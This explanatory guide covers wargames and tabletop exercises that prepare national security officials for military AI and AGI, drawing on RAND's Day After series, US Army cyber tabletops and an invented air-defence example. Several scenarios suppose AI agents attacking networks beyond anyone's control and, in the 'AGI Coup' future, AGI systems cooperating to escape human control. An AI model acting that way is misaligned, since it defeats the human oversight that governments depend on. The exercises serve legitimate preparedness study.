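# Scenario exercises and matrix games that prepare national security officials for military use of advanced AI and AGI

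## What scenario exercises on military AI are

Scenario exercises on military AI are sessions in which officials, officers and analysts work through an imagined crisis involving advanced artificial intelligence and decide what their government should do. Some take two hours around a table, while others need teams, maps, umpires and a day or more of play. The practice goes back at least to 1824, the date of the Prussian Kriegsspiel, a map game for testing staff procedures and tactical understanding. The AI versions deal with military integration, which is the adoption of AI by armed forces, and with artificial general intelligence (AGI), a contested term for AI that matches humans across most or all intellectual tasks.

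### The formats

Practitioners use "game", "exercise" and "simulation" loosely. RAND, a US non-profit research organisation that runs many of these sessions, has called the same series both exercises and games. But the formats differ in how much the players can change, which limits what people can learn from each.

A written scenario is a narrative of a possible future, with no players. A ministry's planners might read a five-page account of a week in which a target-ranking system starts to recommend strikes that its operators cannot explain.

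A tabletop exercise is a facilitated discussion in which players in assigned roles respond to a scenario that unfolds in steps. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise from RAND's "Day After" series on AGI. Players act as the Principals Committee, the cabinet-level committee of the US National Security Council, and advise the President on a cyberattack that turns out to be the work of AI agents outside anyone's control. The organisers write both of the scenario's steps beforehand, so the second briefing contains the same bad news whatever the players recommended after the first.

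In a wargame, by contrast, players' decisions change what happens next. Yuna Wong, who has designed many wargames, described one on AI and deterrence in RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020). In its scenario, China dominated the region, the United States, Japan and South Korea tried to balance against it, and every side had autonomous systems. The designers wanted to know whether making decisions at machine speed would make a conflict escalate at machine speed.

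A matrix game is a wargame with few rules in which players argue why an action should succeed, others argue against it, and an umpire decides, often with dice. A player might argue that a navy's underwater drones will find an enemy submarine because their software was trained on recordings of its sound, and an opponent might reply that the recordings are ten years old. Chris Engle published the format in the United States in 1992. According to the handbook of Wargame Developments, a society of wargamers, he wanted players to role-play an entire country, including its culture and view of itself, which earlier designs had tried to reduce to numbers. The handbook recommends matrix games for the politics and strategy of a whole campaign but warns against using them for the details of a battle.

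Committee games and megagames are related formats. In a committee game, each player has a secret brief with personal aims that may conflict with the group's. Wargame Developments recalls one about war planners in an invented kingdom, in which the players were so keen to reach an agreement by the end that they ignored fatal flaws in their plan. Players in a simulated cabinet committee would probably do something similar. A megagame has 50 to 150 players arranged in a chain of command, so a corps commander has to persuade real people to carry out orders.

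Wargames also differ in adjudication, or how outcomes are decided. The first Kriegsspiel umpires applied rigid rules. After 1870 many dropped the rules and ruled on each clash from experience, a method called free Kriegsspiel. Critics complain that the outcome then depends on one person's whims and that nobody can repeat the game elsewhere. Wargame Developments replies in its handbook that rule-writers have whims too, and that judging a particular situation in detail is more realistic than fixing probabilities in advance for every situation. The free method is attractive for games about advanced AI because nobody has reliable numbers for a clash between two forces of AI agents. But the handbook's defence assumes an umpire who knows the historical period in play. No umpire has that knowledge of AGI, so the rulings in an AGI game are informed guesses, and the arguments players make before a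 ruling may be more valuable than the ruling itself.

### Teaching, rehearsing and producing analysis

Organisers run these sessions to teach, to rehearse a plan or to gather information for analysis. Teaching sessions are meant to improve the players' knowledge or judgement. In a rehearsal, the people who would carry out an existing plan walk through it to find where it could fail. In an analytical session, the players provide information for the people who will read the results.

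The same game can serve more than one purpose. RAND built a strategy game for the Pentagon in support of the 2018 National Defense Strategy, then prepared a boxed version, *Hedgemony*, for graduate students and war colleges. Some players run the US Department of Defense and divide its resources among overseas posture, modernisation and the size of the force, while others play China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The "Day After" exercises also have more than one use. Smith and colleagues present them as research into what issues players try to settle, what capabilities they wish they had, and what playbooks (response plans written before the crisis) should be written. The short description in RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* puts more weight on helping players improve their decisions in a crisis.

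Problems arise when organisers design an exercise for one purpose and draw conclusions for another. Smith and colleagues made small changes to the scenario and the options between their four runs (a run is one playing by one group) to sharpen the discussion. That is a sensible way to teach or collect ideas, but a poor basis for comparing the groups, because a difference between two runs could come from the altered text. The make-up of the groups also varied. The third had one current or former government official among twelve players, while all eleven players in the fourth were officials. This variation need not matter for teaching, but it matters a great deal for research into how officials decide. RAND's report is fairly careful here. It lists what came up and leaves judgements about the best policies until many more runs have taken place.

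Building a lesson into the scenario causes a different problem. A designer who wants officers to learn that automated targeting makes mistakes might write a scenario in which it makes one. If most players then distrust the system, the result mainly reflects the script. Conversely, even when a research game leaves its ending open and its facts ambiguous, players may come away confident in a lesson that the organisers never intended and would not defend.

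A rehearsal requires a plan, and AGI exercises seldom have one to practise. Players in RAND's exercises remarked that the United States had no plan for the crisis they faced. Calling such a session a rehearsal lets officials believe they have practised a planned response when they have improvised one.

### What military integration covers

Military uses of AI range from office software to weapons. Decision-support systems summarise intelligence, draft plans, track supplies or propose targets to a human. Autonomous weapons can select and attack targets once a person has activated them. Cyber agents carry out many steps of an attack or defence on a network without a human directing each one. An exercise "about military AI" can concern any of these, and players who don't know which is meant will argue about different things.

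The United States moved quickly along this range in 2026. In its January strategy, the Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense, describes AI integration as a race in which the US military must build on its lead. The Pentagon has made the use of GenAI.mil, its department-wide generative AI platform, compulsory and placed technical experts in operational units to spread it (Collins, 2026, *All About GenAI.mil Task Force, the Team Accelerating Pentagon's AI Transformation*). In September, Cameron Stanley, who heads the Pentagon's digital and AI office, put the platform's users at up to two million a week, compared with perhaps 80,000 people using any AI before the launch (MeriTalk, *Pentagon Official*). The department's figure shows how widely the tool has spread but gives little idea of how far AI has entered decisions about force, since it counts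 a clerk drafting a contract the same as an officer planning a strike.

The Pentagon has agreements with seven technology companies, including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX, to use AI in classified work. The Saudi newspaper Okaz, in *البنتاغون يعزز ترسانته الرقمية بشراكات سرية* ("The Pentagon strengthens its digital arsenal with secret partnerships"), reports that this work includes operational planning and weapons targeting. Anthropic, which is in a dispute with the Pentagon, is not one of the seven.

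Directive 3000.09 governs autonomous weapons and requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, explain that this does not require manual control, so a person may assess the surroundings and decide to deploy a weapon that then operates alone. Senior officials normally review such a weapon twice, before formal development and again before fielding. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the review for an urgent military need, and Congress now wants written notice within 30 days when that happens. An exercise can present a waiver request in the middle of a crisis to officials who have never had to decide on one.

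### What AGI means

Smith and colleagues describe two families of AGI definition. The first requires an AI system to perform every intellectual task that a human can, at human level or better, while the second is based on whether it can rapidly go on to superhuman levels. Definitions differ because people disagree about how broad the abilities must be, which humans to compare the machine with (an average adult or a leading expert), and whether the capacity to improve itself is part of the definition or a likely consequence.

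American lawmakers have not settled on a definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI). An earlier Senate bill would have created an "Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee" at the Pentagon. The version that became law, *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535* (U.S. Congress, 2025), removed AGI from the committee's name but kept it in the list of duties, without defining it. (The NDAA, or National Defense Authorization Act, is the annual law that sets US defence policy.) Representative Harrigan's proposed amendment to the following year's act, *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026), defines AGI as systems that match or exceed human experts across a wide variety of domains, including chemical and biological applications, cyber offence, persuasion, research and self-improvement.

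These definitions would classify real systems differently. A system that outperformed specialists in all of Harrigan's domains but failed at routine tasks most adults manage would plausibly be AGI under the amendment but not under the every-task definition. The terms have since become even less clear. In October 2026, President Trump directed the federal government to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to the CBS News report *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*, so an official document may now use the stronger term for an ordinary chatbot.

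It is more practical for exercise writers to specify what the AI system in a scenario can do than to label it AGI. They can state which networks it can enter, whether it can copy itself, and how it compares with the best human analyst. Players can then take part even if they disagree about whether the system is AGI.

### Why officials turn to games

Governments usually prepare for war by studying earlier wars, but nobody has yet managed a national security crisis caused by AGI. Analysts therefore have no record to study and cannot be sure which factors to consider. Smith and colleagues base their case for gaming on a 1996 essay by Edward Parson, which asked what one can learn from a game. They use it to argue that gaming suits problems in which the relationships are unknown or the important factors are poorly understood. A calculation or a model usually works better if an analyst knows how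 the parts of a problem connect, but otherwise it can help to have people with different responsibilities work through the problem and see where their decisions conflict. RAND's players found one such connection, between who had launched the attack and which responses remained open.

Wong draws a related point from Thomas Schelling, the economist and RAND wargamer, that even clever people cannot list the things that have not occurred to them. A person writing a scenario has that limit. A game adds other people's ideas, which helps more when those people think differently from one another, and RAND kept its exercise short and free of preparation partly so that many kinds of people could play it. The results are still hypotheses, because a connection that four groups noticed may be real or may be something that people with similar careers tend to believe.

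RAND's other argument is that the US government is unlikely to deal with the effects of AGI mainly through policy made in advance, because those effects could be very large and their form is so uncertain. Smith and colleagues expect policy to form instead through crises and incidents that demand a response. If so, the useful work beforehand is contingency planning, and exercises show which contingencies have no plan. They support this forecast more by reasoning from uncertainty than with evidence from other technologies. Congress has in effect taken the opposite view by ordering the Pentagon to draw up a "proactive policy" for systems that approach or achieve AGI. Even if Congress is right, contingency planning is still useful, because a committee with a written policy still has to work out what to do on the first night of an attack.

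Scenario exercises can be useful even to people who don't believe AGI is near. Jim Mitre, who directs RAND's division for global and emerging risks, said in a 2025 interview with RAND that he did not know the most plausible course of AI over the next five years, but that AGI is plausible and its consequences would be so great that it is prudent to think them through. The same argument would justify preparing for many improbable disasters, and it doesn't show how much effort each deserves. A stronger reason for the exercises is that they bring together technologists, who Mitre said are a little out of their depth on national security, and people in national security, many of whom he said are not up to speed on where the technology might be going.

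### Who runs the exercises, and for whom

The most visible organiser is RAND's Center for the Geopolitics of AGI. The centre claims in *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI* to have run "hundreds" of simulations for policymakers, industry leaders, academics and international partners. That figure counts individual sessions, and the published report on the cyberattack scenario covers four. The players in those four sessions included civil servants, political appointees and a few military officials from the departments of War, State, the Treasury and Commerce and from the intelligence agencies, as well as RAND analysts and people from universities and think tanks. RAND pays for the work from its own income and from gifts, including gifts from or through Open Philanthropy, Longview and Jaan Tallinn. It states that donors have no influence over findings. Several of those donors also support work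 on catastrophic risks from AI, and that may influence which scenarios get written.

War colleges use games to teach officers, which is the use RAND had in mind for *Hedgemony*. Smaller non-profit groups run longer strategy games in which teams play governments and AI companies. Defence ministries hold exercises for their own staff, but many of these are classified, so research institutes are overrepresented in the public evidence.

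Congress has also begun to order exercises. The fiscal 2026 NDAA requires Pentagon tabletop exercises to develop concepts for employing forces and to compare ways of commanding cyber operations, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026). These exercises are plainly meant for analysis. The act orders no exercises on AGI, but Section 1535 required the Secretary of Defense to set up an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee by 1 April 2026, chaired by the Deputy Secretary and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and including the second-ranking officers of the armed services. Besides the policy on advanced AI, the committee has to forecast the technologies that could lead to AGI, assess what adversaries are doing, and work out how humans could override such systems.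 It must meet at least every three months, report to Congress by 31 January 2027, and close at the end of 2027.

Basumallik and colleagues found no public evidence as of 30 June 2026 that the committee existed or had met, though the Pentagon does not have to announce either. Senator Jim Banks wrote in March to ask for a briefing on the plans. The act provides no staff or money, and the committee may meet only three or four times before its report is due. Basumallik and colleagues worry that its busy members will delegate the work to subordinates, who could satisfy Congress with a document and leave the hard disagreements for later.

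Harrigan's proposed amendment, offered in June 2026, would go further. It would have the Pentagon's digital and AI office conduct classified and unclassified scenario exercises, wargames and tabletops on how AGI could cause a crisis, upset existing operational plans or open opportunities for the United States. The office would then write response plans, including how to work with AI developers and the owners of large computing clusters, and look for gaps in authority and personnel. Separately from this analysis, a programme would teach generals and admirals about AI. The amendment does not expressly call for anyone to rehearse the new plans.

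### The formats compared

In the table, the figures for the tabletop exercise come from Smith and colleagues, and the player numbers for the megagame come from Wargame Developments. The other lengths and numbers are customary, and organisers vary them freely.

| Format | Length | Players | Preparation | Repeatability | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written scenario | Under an hour to read | None | None for readers | Complete: the text stays the same | How people would react; anything the author failed to imagine |
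| Short tabletop exercise | Two hours | 10–16 | None for players; organisers write every step beforehand | High: RAND ran one scenario four times in two months | How an opponent would answer the players' choices |
| Committee game | A few hours | About 5–12 | A shared brief, plus a secret one for each player | Fair, with new players each time | Whether the agreed plan would work |
| Matrix game | A few hours | About 4–8 roles, or small teams | Short role briefs and a practised umpire | Fair: same opening, different arguments | The detail of combat; the true odds of an action |
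| Free Kriegsspiel | Half a day or more | Two teams | Maps, forces and an expert umpire | Low: rulings depend on the umpire | Whether another umpire would have ruled the same way |
| Longer strategy game | A day or more | Several teams | Rules, role briefs and trained facilitators | Low to fair, because of cost | Which of its many assumptions produced the result |
| Megagame | Usually a day | 50–150 | Full briefs for all players and a team of umpires | Low, because of its size | Which of hundreds of decisions caused an outcome |

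## Setting the aim and writing the scenario

Starting with what players should be able to do after the exercise is safer than starting with a format, because organisers who choose the format first tend to change everything else to fit it. Next, the organiser chooses the decision players will face, the date of the crisis and the abilities of the AI, and only then writes the injects, the pieces of new information that players receive during play.

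### The aim

In 2016 the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment reviewed 12 past exercises and games and found that many had unclear or contradictory objectives. In *Wargaming Dos and Don'ts*, Fridheim (2022) describes one that he helped to design. A ministry wanted a one-day game to prepare for an international crisis exercise. The ministry hoped to improve its internal working methods, introduce players to the coming scenario and practise its procedures for dealing with international organisations. The schedule failed within 20 minutes, as one player after another asked for more time. Fridheim concludes that the ministry needed a briefing, a staff exercise and an exploratory wargame, ideally over several days.

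AI exercises are prone to the same mistake. Officials who know little about the technology want someone to explain it to them, their ministry wants a plan, and the researchers want data. A workable aim names a player, an action and a condition. "Raise awareness of AGI" is too vague to guide a scenario writer. A better aim would be for a duty minister to decide within 30 minutes whether to disconnect a logistics agent that has begun ordering supplies nobody requested, and to name the official who will do it. The writer then knows that the scenario needs a logistics agent, a deadline and a chain of authority, and the organisers can check afterwards whether the minister achieved this.

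Research aims differ from training aims because people other than the participants use the results. A group could fully answer RAND's questions about judgements, capabilities and playbooks but learn very little itself.

Designers may have to probe to learn what the sponsor really wants. According to Fridheim, sponsors often ask for a game when they actually want to train their staff in procedures, and a request for a mock press conference is a common clue. Some also list subjects that the game must avoid. In an exercise on military AI, it helps to ask early whether the sponsor wants to exclude the failure of a system the ministry has just bought. Fridheim's institute now settles such questions with a checklist, and he credits it with cutting the budgets of some smaller games by up to half.

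### The US Army's exercises with technology executives

The US Army has held two AI tabletop exercises with technology executives. Army Secretary Dan Driscoll hosted about 15 chief executives at the first, in September 2025. It led to Project ARIA, a programme to supply AI to front-line units, automate budgeting and manage supply chains. The second, on 27 April 2026, was meant to speed up the adoption of AI agents for cyber defence, according to the U.S. Army's *Army convenes industry leaders for AI tabletop exercise focused on cyber defense* (2026). Senior executives from 14 companies, including Microsoft, OpenAI and CrowdStrike, spent half a day at the Pentagon. The Special Competitive Studies Project, an American non-profit, designed and moderated the session.

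The scenario for the Army's AI cyber wargame with industry was set in 2027, during a crisis in the Indo-Pacific. An adversary used AI to launch waves of cyberattacks that adapted to the Army's defences faster than people could respond. Breaking Defense's *Army plans fast follow-up to AI cyber wargame with industry* describes a freeform seminar in which each executive suggested how to handle the conflict and officers then asked questions. The group also discussed how to lure and manipulate enemy AI agents, according to Axios' *Army turns to tech giants to map out AI cyber defenses* (2026).

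Most of the design followed from the aim. The organisers asked companies that develop or sell AI tools which existing ones could give defenders an advantage, a question that presupposes AI should do the defending. They also wrote a threat too fast for human defenders, so proposing human approval of each response would have seemed like proposing defeat. In keeping with the aim, the Army planned to buy some of the suggested tools with money it had already set aside, give them to two cyber defence units and run pilots of 30 to 90 days.

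This is a reasonable way to survey a market, but it is poor evidence that the tools work or that agents should have more autonomy, because the exercise didn't test the tools and the scenario favored automation from the start. The most interesting result was a list of 19 points written by Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, who heads Army Cyber Command. None of them was a product. He told Breaking Defense and other reporters that his command probably needed a "risk acceptance continuum", meaning a policy on how much freedom agents should have as a threat grows. An exercise meant to help write that policy would need agents that sometimes make serious mistakes, and players who must decide when to take authority back.

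### The decision

A subject such as "AI in command" is too broad to play. Players need a decision that belongs to their role, has a deadline and leaves at least two options that an informed person could defend. The deadline gives waiting consequences. Without one, officials can keep asking for more analysis, as they often would at work.

In RAND's Two Moonshots scenario, for example, China announces a $200 billion programme to reach AGI within twelve months, while an American company claims to have reached it already and asks the US government for immediate support. Officials have to decide how to respond before they know whether the company's claim is true.

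Some players avoid committing to a choice even when the decision is well written. NATO Allied Command Transformation's *NATO Wargaming Handbook* warns that some players refuse to make decisions because they fear being judged. Organisers can reduce that fear by telling players beforehand whether the notes will name anyone and who will read them. This matters especially when a player's superior is in the room, or when the decision concerns a system that the player's office approved.

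### The date

RAND sets its AGI exercises 12 to 18 months in the future. Smith and colleagues chose this short interval because AI is improving quickly and they wanted to explore what a near-term crisis could look like. They tell players to assume that today's politics, technology and vulnerabilities persist unless the scenario specifies a change. Players can then rely on the laws, alliances and forces they know, which prevents a good deal of argument.

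*America Should Assume the Worst About AI* (Chorev and Predd, 2025) gives a political reason for looking at the near future. It argues that AI could force leaders to deal with it this decade, perhaps within the current presidential term. Earlier events that overturned sitting presidents' plans include the September 11 attacks and Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Chorev and Predd write that policymakers could see many of the forces behind such events but mostly failed to plan for their hardest consequences.

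However, setting a scenario in the near future can make its world inconsistent. In RAND's rogue-agent scenario, AI agents take control of factories in a world otherwise much like the present. AI capable of this would probably have already changed armies and economies. Players can accept the simplification for two hours, but they shouldn't treat the rest of that world as a forecast.

A distant date is better for decisions with long-term effects, such as buying an air-defence system that will serve for 30 years. It may also free officials from defending this year's budget. But every added year brings more assumptions for players to dispute. Backcasting helps with this. Players start from a future event and work backwards to what governments could have done before it. Smith and colleagues include this step in some runs of their near-term exercises, but backcasting is probably more useful with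 a distant date, because it ends in decisions that officials can take now.

An organiser can choose between the two by asking whether the players' current powers and equipment would still exist on the scenario's date. If they wouldn't, the organiser has to rewrite the roles as well as the news.

### One crisis or several futures

An exercise built on a single crisis gives players time to go into detail, and organisers can repeat it with other groups. But a decision that looks sensible in one crisis may look foolish if AI develops differently, so RAND writes many crises and plays them separately. Its team had completed 52 runs across nine scenarios when RAND's Rich Girven described the programme. He said its goal was preparedness rather than prediction.

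Other organisers work with several futures at once. *AI National Security Scenarios*, from the Canadian think tank CIGI, draws on a full-day exercise that CIGI held in spring 2025 with the Privy Council Office, which supports Canada's prime minister and cabinet. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, wrote five futures that differ mainly in how fast AI progresses and how few organisations control its development. A single story can also have more than one ending. AI 2027, a narrative about the arrival of superhuman AI, has a second, more hopeful ending, written after the first from roughly the same premises.

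A group that spends 40 minutes on each of four contrasting futures may have time only for a first reaction to each. Contrasting futures are most useful when the organiser keeps the decision the same and changes the circumstances around it, so that players can see which of their reasons depended on the original scenario.

### How RAND built its eight AGI futures

Pavel, Ke and colleagues (2025) wrote eight scenarios for RAND in *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations*. They drew on assumption-based planning, a RAND method in which analysts list the assumptions beneath a plan, ask which could fail and choose signposts that would warn of failure. They assumed throughout that AGI is possible and will transform the world, and varied other assumptions.

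They began with published research and, because there was little theory to build on, added statements from industry, journalists and technologists. They then drafted scenarios, choosing them for the size of their consequences rather than their probability, and revised the drafts after testing them in 26 interviews with AI researchers and geopolitical thinkers, including former policymakers. The resulting grid has two axes. One is whether a single actor leads AGI development or several race closely. The other is the outcome: the United States gains, its adversaries gain, both lose power, or development stops.

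The grid gives only the outline of each future. The assumptions show how a world might get there, and the table summarizes the main ones.

| Future | Who develops AGI | Outcome | Assumptions that carry the story |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads | Several actors | The United States gains | AI favours neither attack nor defence; allies cooperate to restrict chips |
| Cold War 2 | Several actors | US adversaries gain | Only large firms and states can afford AGI; attempts to deny it to rivals fail |
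| The Wild Frontier | Several actors | Both sides lose power | AGI is cheap, and states cannot stop its spread |
| The Corked Bottle | Several actors | Development stops | A serious accident comes early enough to produce a treaty |
| The New '90s | One leader | The United States gains | AI favours attack, so Washington takes direct control; the country needs little outside help |
| Authoritarian Advantage | One leader | China gains | AGI makes central control work better and gives autocrats honest advice |
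| The AGI Coup | One leader | Both sides lose power | Safeguards fail, and AGI systems cooperate to escape human control |
| Mushroom Cloud Computing | One leader | Development stops | China fears falling behind for good; control of key supplies can block a rival |

Some of these futures fit their categories poorly. Cold War 2 describes rough parity between the United States and China and counts as a gain for adversaries only because America loses its earlier lead. In The Corked Bottle, where development has supposedly stopped, both powers secretly continue to fund it. Pavel and colleagues acknowledge that the two axes affect each other. They also note that they interviewed mainly AI experts, so the set may give too much weight to technical causes and miss what those experts overlook. The even grid does not mean that the eight futures are equally likely.

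The assumptions are more useful to an exercise writer than the eight stories. For example, the writer can ask players whether a defence ministry should share its best AI model with allies, first in a world where AGI is expensive and then in an otherwise identical world where it is cheap. If players favour sharing in both worlds, cost was not their reason, but if their answer changes, the ministry knows to monitor the cost of AGI.

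### What the AI can do

A capability sheet is a short list of what the AI in the scenario can and cannot do. It should cover what information the system receives, what it can act on, how fast it works and how often it makes mistakes. It should also record the conditions of any tests, since officials may learn little about wartime performance from an error rate measured in a calm trial. The most useful entries are often about control, such as who can stop the system, how long that takes and what else stops working as a result.

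Organisers need a full version of the scenario even if players receive only part of it. In Two Moonshots, the company's claim to have AGI may be true or false, and one theme from the runs was the need for credible technical verification. This uncertainty is fair because real officials would face it. But if the organisers haven't decided what the system can do, the facilitator will have to invent answers, and may invent different ones for the next group.

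### Portraying a system more capable than its players

A human writer cannot script a strategy that no human would think of. In 2019 the Army War College took on this problem by gathering about two dozen officers and civilian experts to find ways to imitate a military AI that did not yet exist. Breaking Defense's *Simulating A Super Brain* is by a reporter who took part as an invited expert and whose expenses the Army paid. The college wanted its own designers to turn the ideas into a computer simulation or tabletop game within 10 months, without new money. The organisers hoped that the game, planned for 2020, would persuade Army leaders to support a larger AI effort. One participant expected money to follow once busy senior leaders had seen it.

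Most of the suggestions gave the AI side an advantage that ordinary players could use. Organisers could time the moves with a chess clock and allow the AI side longer to think, or give it more players so that it came up with more strategies. An umpire could show the AI side the current positions of the pieces and show its opponents the positions from a turn or two earlier. Orders from the side without AI could take a turn to arrive, to imitate slower staff work. The AI team could sit together while the opposing commander and his brigades worked in separate rooms and communicated through the umpire. With a computer game, organisers could post the AI side's position online to collect hundreds of suggestions, or plug in real AI programs and replace them as better ones appeared.

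These methods imitate speed and information well but insight much less well, because ten people with extra time still produce human ideas. Using them to persuade is also circular. If the designer delays one side's orders by two turns and that side loses, the game has shown that a two-turn delay is harmful, but not that any AI would remove such a delay. It would be more honest to play the same battle with no delay, a short one and a long one, and see how large the advantage must be before it changes the result.

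A hidden advantage is one of four practical ways to portray the AI.

| Method | How it works | Suitable aim | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed capability sheet | Organisers write down abilities and limits before play | Deciding how much authority to give a system | The AI can surprise players only in ways the writer foresaw |
| Expert who speaks for the AI | A specialist answers questions in the system's role | Learning to question a system's advice | The expert's knowledge and manner colour every answer |
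| Hidden advantage | One side secretly gets more time, fresher information or sight of its opponents' orders | Experiencing a faster or better-informed opponent | The size of the advantage may settle the outcome |
| AI model in the role | A current model reads the situation and responds | Seeing how people treat advice that no human wrote | Today's model stands in for a future one, and its answers may vary between runs |

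For most exercises with officials, a fixed sheet is the best starting point, because players can challenge it and another group can use it unchanged. An expert can fill the gaps as long as they also follow the sheet. Letting the AI side read its opponents' written orders is a simple way to portray a system that predicts people well, but the organisers should tell players afterwards that they did this, or players may leave believing they have seen what AI can do.

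### The injects

Every inject should put pressure on the decision named in the aim. In its handbook, NATO Allied Command Transformation lists scripted injects as a source of friction, along with scarce resources, conflicting information and unfamiliar capabilities. Friction takes players out of comfortable situations and exposes gaps they would otherwise miss. The command also warns against giving players so much information that they lose sight of the purpose.

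A writer can test each inject by asking what a player might do differently after hearing it. An alarming news bulletin that does not make any option more or less attractive should be cut. The writer should also keep one spare inject for a group that agrees too early, and decide beforehand which inject to drop if time runs short.

### An example: an AI planner and air defence

The author invented the following scenario as an illustration, including its country, system and figures. A defence ministry must decide whether an AI planner may order air-defence missile batteries to fire without human approval.

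The aim is for each senior official to be able, after three hours, to write an order that grants or refuses this authority. An order that grants it must state the permitted targets, the area, the time limit and who can withdraw permission. The organisers check the orders for these four items and do not mark players on whether they grant the authority.

**Date.** Twelve months from the day of play, with today's forces and laws.

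**Capability sheet.**

| Item | What players know |
|---|---|
| Task | Matches incoming aircraft, drones and missiles to available batteries |
| Information | Military radar, civil flight plans and transponder signals |
| Speed | Two seconds per target; an officer needs 40 seconds to approve each one |
| Errors in trials | Labelled 2 of 4,000 friendly or civil aircraft as hostile; officers given 40 seconds each made 1 such error on the same set |
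| Untested conditions | Heavy jamming; drones that imitate light aircraft |
| Limits | Cannot move batteries, change its own priorities or reach other networks |
| Control | The air operations centre can suspend it in 15 seconds; officers then approve every shot |

**Turn 1.** At dawn, 60 drones cross the coast within six minutes. Three officers can approve 27 engagements in that time, so 33 drones go unchallenged. They destroy two power stations and kill 14 people. Intelligence analysts expect another wave in 12 hours. Six more qualified officers can arrive in 36 hours, which would raise the limit to 81 engagements in six minutes. The ministry's staff offer three options:

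- Keep human approval and wait for the extra officers.
- Let the planner task batteries against low, slow targets along the coast for 36 hours.
- Let it task them against anything it labels hostile, nationwide, for 72 hours.

Groups tend to settle on a middle option, so the scenario gives the coastal one its own drawback. Small aircraft are evacuating patients from the islands, and they also fly low and slow. For the nationwide option, players can estimate the number of errors. About 1,300 friendly or civil aircraft cross the country's radar each day, or 3,900 over three days. At the trial's error rates, the planner would mislabel about two of them and the officers about one. An alert player will notice that this difference is too small to show that the officers are better, and that nobody ran the trial under attack.

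*Inject 1, after 20 minutes:* an ally reports that four of its helicopters will enter the coastal area this afternoon. The planner cannot read their identification codes until midnight.

**Turn 2.** Twenty hours later, the batteries have 65 missiles left and the next delivery is three days away. An analyst discovers that the planner has consistently protected an air base ahead of a port city of 300,000 people, following priorities that the ministry approved two years ago. The result was much the same whether the players gave the planner authority to fire or kept human approval, because the hurried officers accepted almost all of its recommendations. The players must now decide whether to grant, change or withdraw that authority, and whether to keep the priorities.

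Inject 2 comes at the start of the turn. A medical aircraft with a broken transponder is nine minutes from the coast. Who tells the batteries to hold fire, and how?

*Inject 3, 20 minutes before the end:* attackers have begun flying drones along the routes of light aircraft. The supplier offers an update that should recognise these drones, but nobody has tested it.

The organisers need only one version of the second turn, rather than three, because it assumes that officers under pressure defer to the planner whatever was chosen in the first turn. Pavel and colleagues call this tendency automation bias and note that it is more common when people must decide quickly or cannot easily check the machine's judgement. The assumption is therefore plausible, but the writer chose "almost all", and the facilitator should say so in the closing discussion. Otherwise officials could reasonably conclude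 that the exercise had proved human approval useless.

### Signs of a failing scenario

If a scenario has only one sensible answer, participants agree quickly and then spend a long time discussing wording. This usually happens because only one of the options is serious. Before the exercise, the organiser can ask colleagues to write half a page in favour of each option. If nobody can defend one of them, the scenario's facts need changing. In the air-defence example, having nine officers on duty from the start would remove most of the case for delegation, and a planner that never made mistakes would remove most of the case against it.

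Players give up when the AI in a scenario has no limits. If the facilitator answers every proposal by saying the AI has foreseen it, players soon either stop making proposals or want to switch off every network in the country. Many players in RAND's rogue-agent exercises thought that an effective response might be nearly impossible once the agents had spread so far. That can be a fair finding about preparation, but it leaves players little to practise during the crisis. Scenario writers can prevent this by giving the AI needs and limits, such as computing power it must keep running or a network it cannot enter, and facilitators can let good ideas succeed with drawbacks.

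When players dispute the premise, they stop asking "What should we do?" and start asking "Could it really do that?" Some of this comes from the habit of treating the unfamiliar as improbable, which Thomas Schelling described in a passage Pavel and colleagues quote. But an air-defence officer who objects that no battery works that way may be right, in which case the organiser should correct the sheet. For other doubts, the facilitator can allow five minutes at the start, record them and ask players to accept the premise for the session. It also helps to give the AI only as much ability as the dilemma requires; the air-defence planner, for instance, doesn't need to be AGI.

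AI development can also overtake a scenario. The warning sign is a player who mentions that a system already in service does what the scenario presents as next year's surprise. The Army held its second exercise in the same month that Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.4-Cyber appeared. Axios reports that Eubank told reporters that what his command had expected in 12 to 18 months "has arrived today". RAND sets its crises the same distance ahead. The Centre for Future Generations worked on its scenarios from August 2024 to April 2025, revised them as AI developed and then declared a cut-off date. Exercise writers can also put a cut-off date on the capability sheet and ask a technical specialist to check the sheet again in the week before play. They should describe abilities instead of naming current models, and set the scenario's date relative to the day of the session. The first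 turn of RAND's exercise on the rogue agents is set in late 2025 or early 2026, so anyone who plays it now has to move the date and check which of its assumptions still hold.

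## Running a two-hour crisis exercise

Once organisers have a scenario, they need a procedure for playing it. RAND has described its two-hour Day After AGI format in enough detail for others to copy.

### Where the format comes from

RAND developed the Day After exercise in the early 1990s for the US Air Force, which needed to know how the spread of nuclear weapons would affect American strategy after the Cold War. *"The Day After..." Study* (Millot, Molander and Wilson, 1993) describes groups of 6 to 12 people who advised an imaginary president in three steps. On "the day of", an event upset the nuclear status quo, such as Moscow losing control of the Soviet arsenal. On "the day after", somebody had used a nuclear weapon. The last step returned to "the day before", months or years earlier, when the government could still prevent the crisis or limit the damage. Each step ended with a decision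 memo to the president. Across four scenarios, 239 people took part at least once.

The researchers rejected a literature review because it would have covered only people who publish, interviews because they would have taken too long, and a questionnaire because its percentages would have suggested more precision than they could claim. They also rejected a two-sided game in which one group played the United States and another a new nuclear power. Each game might have unfolded differently, making it hard to compare the groups' strategies, and running it would have distracted the staff from watching the players. The AGI exercises keep the single side and the fixed script.

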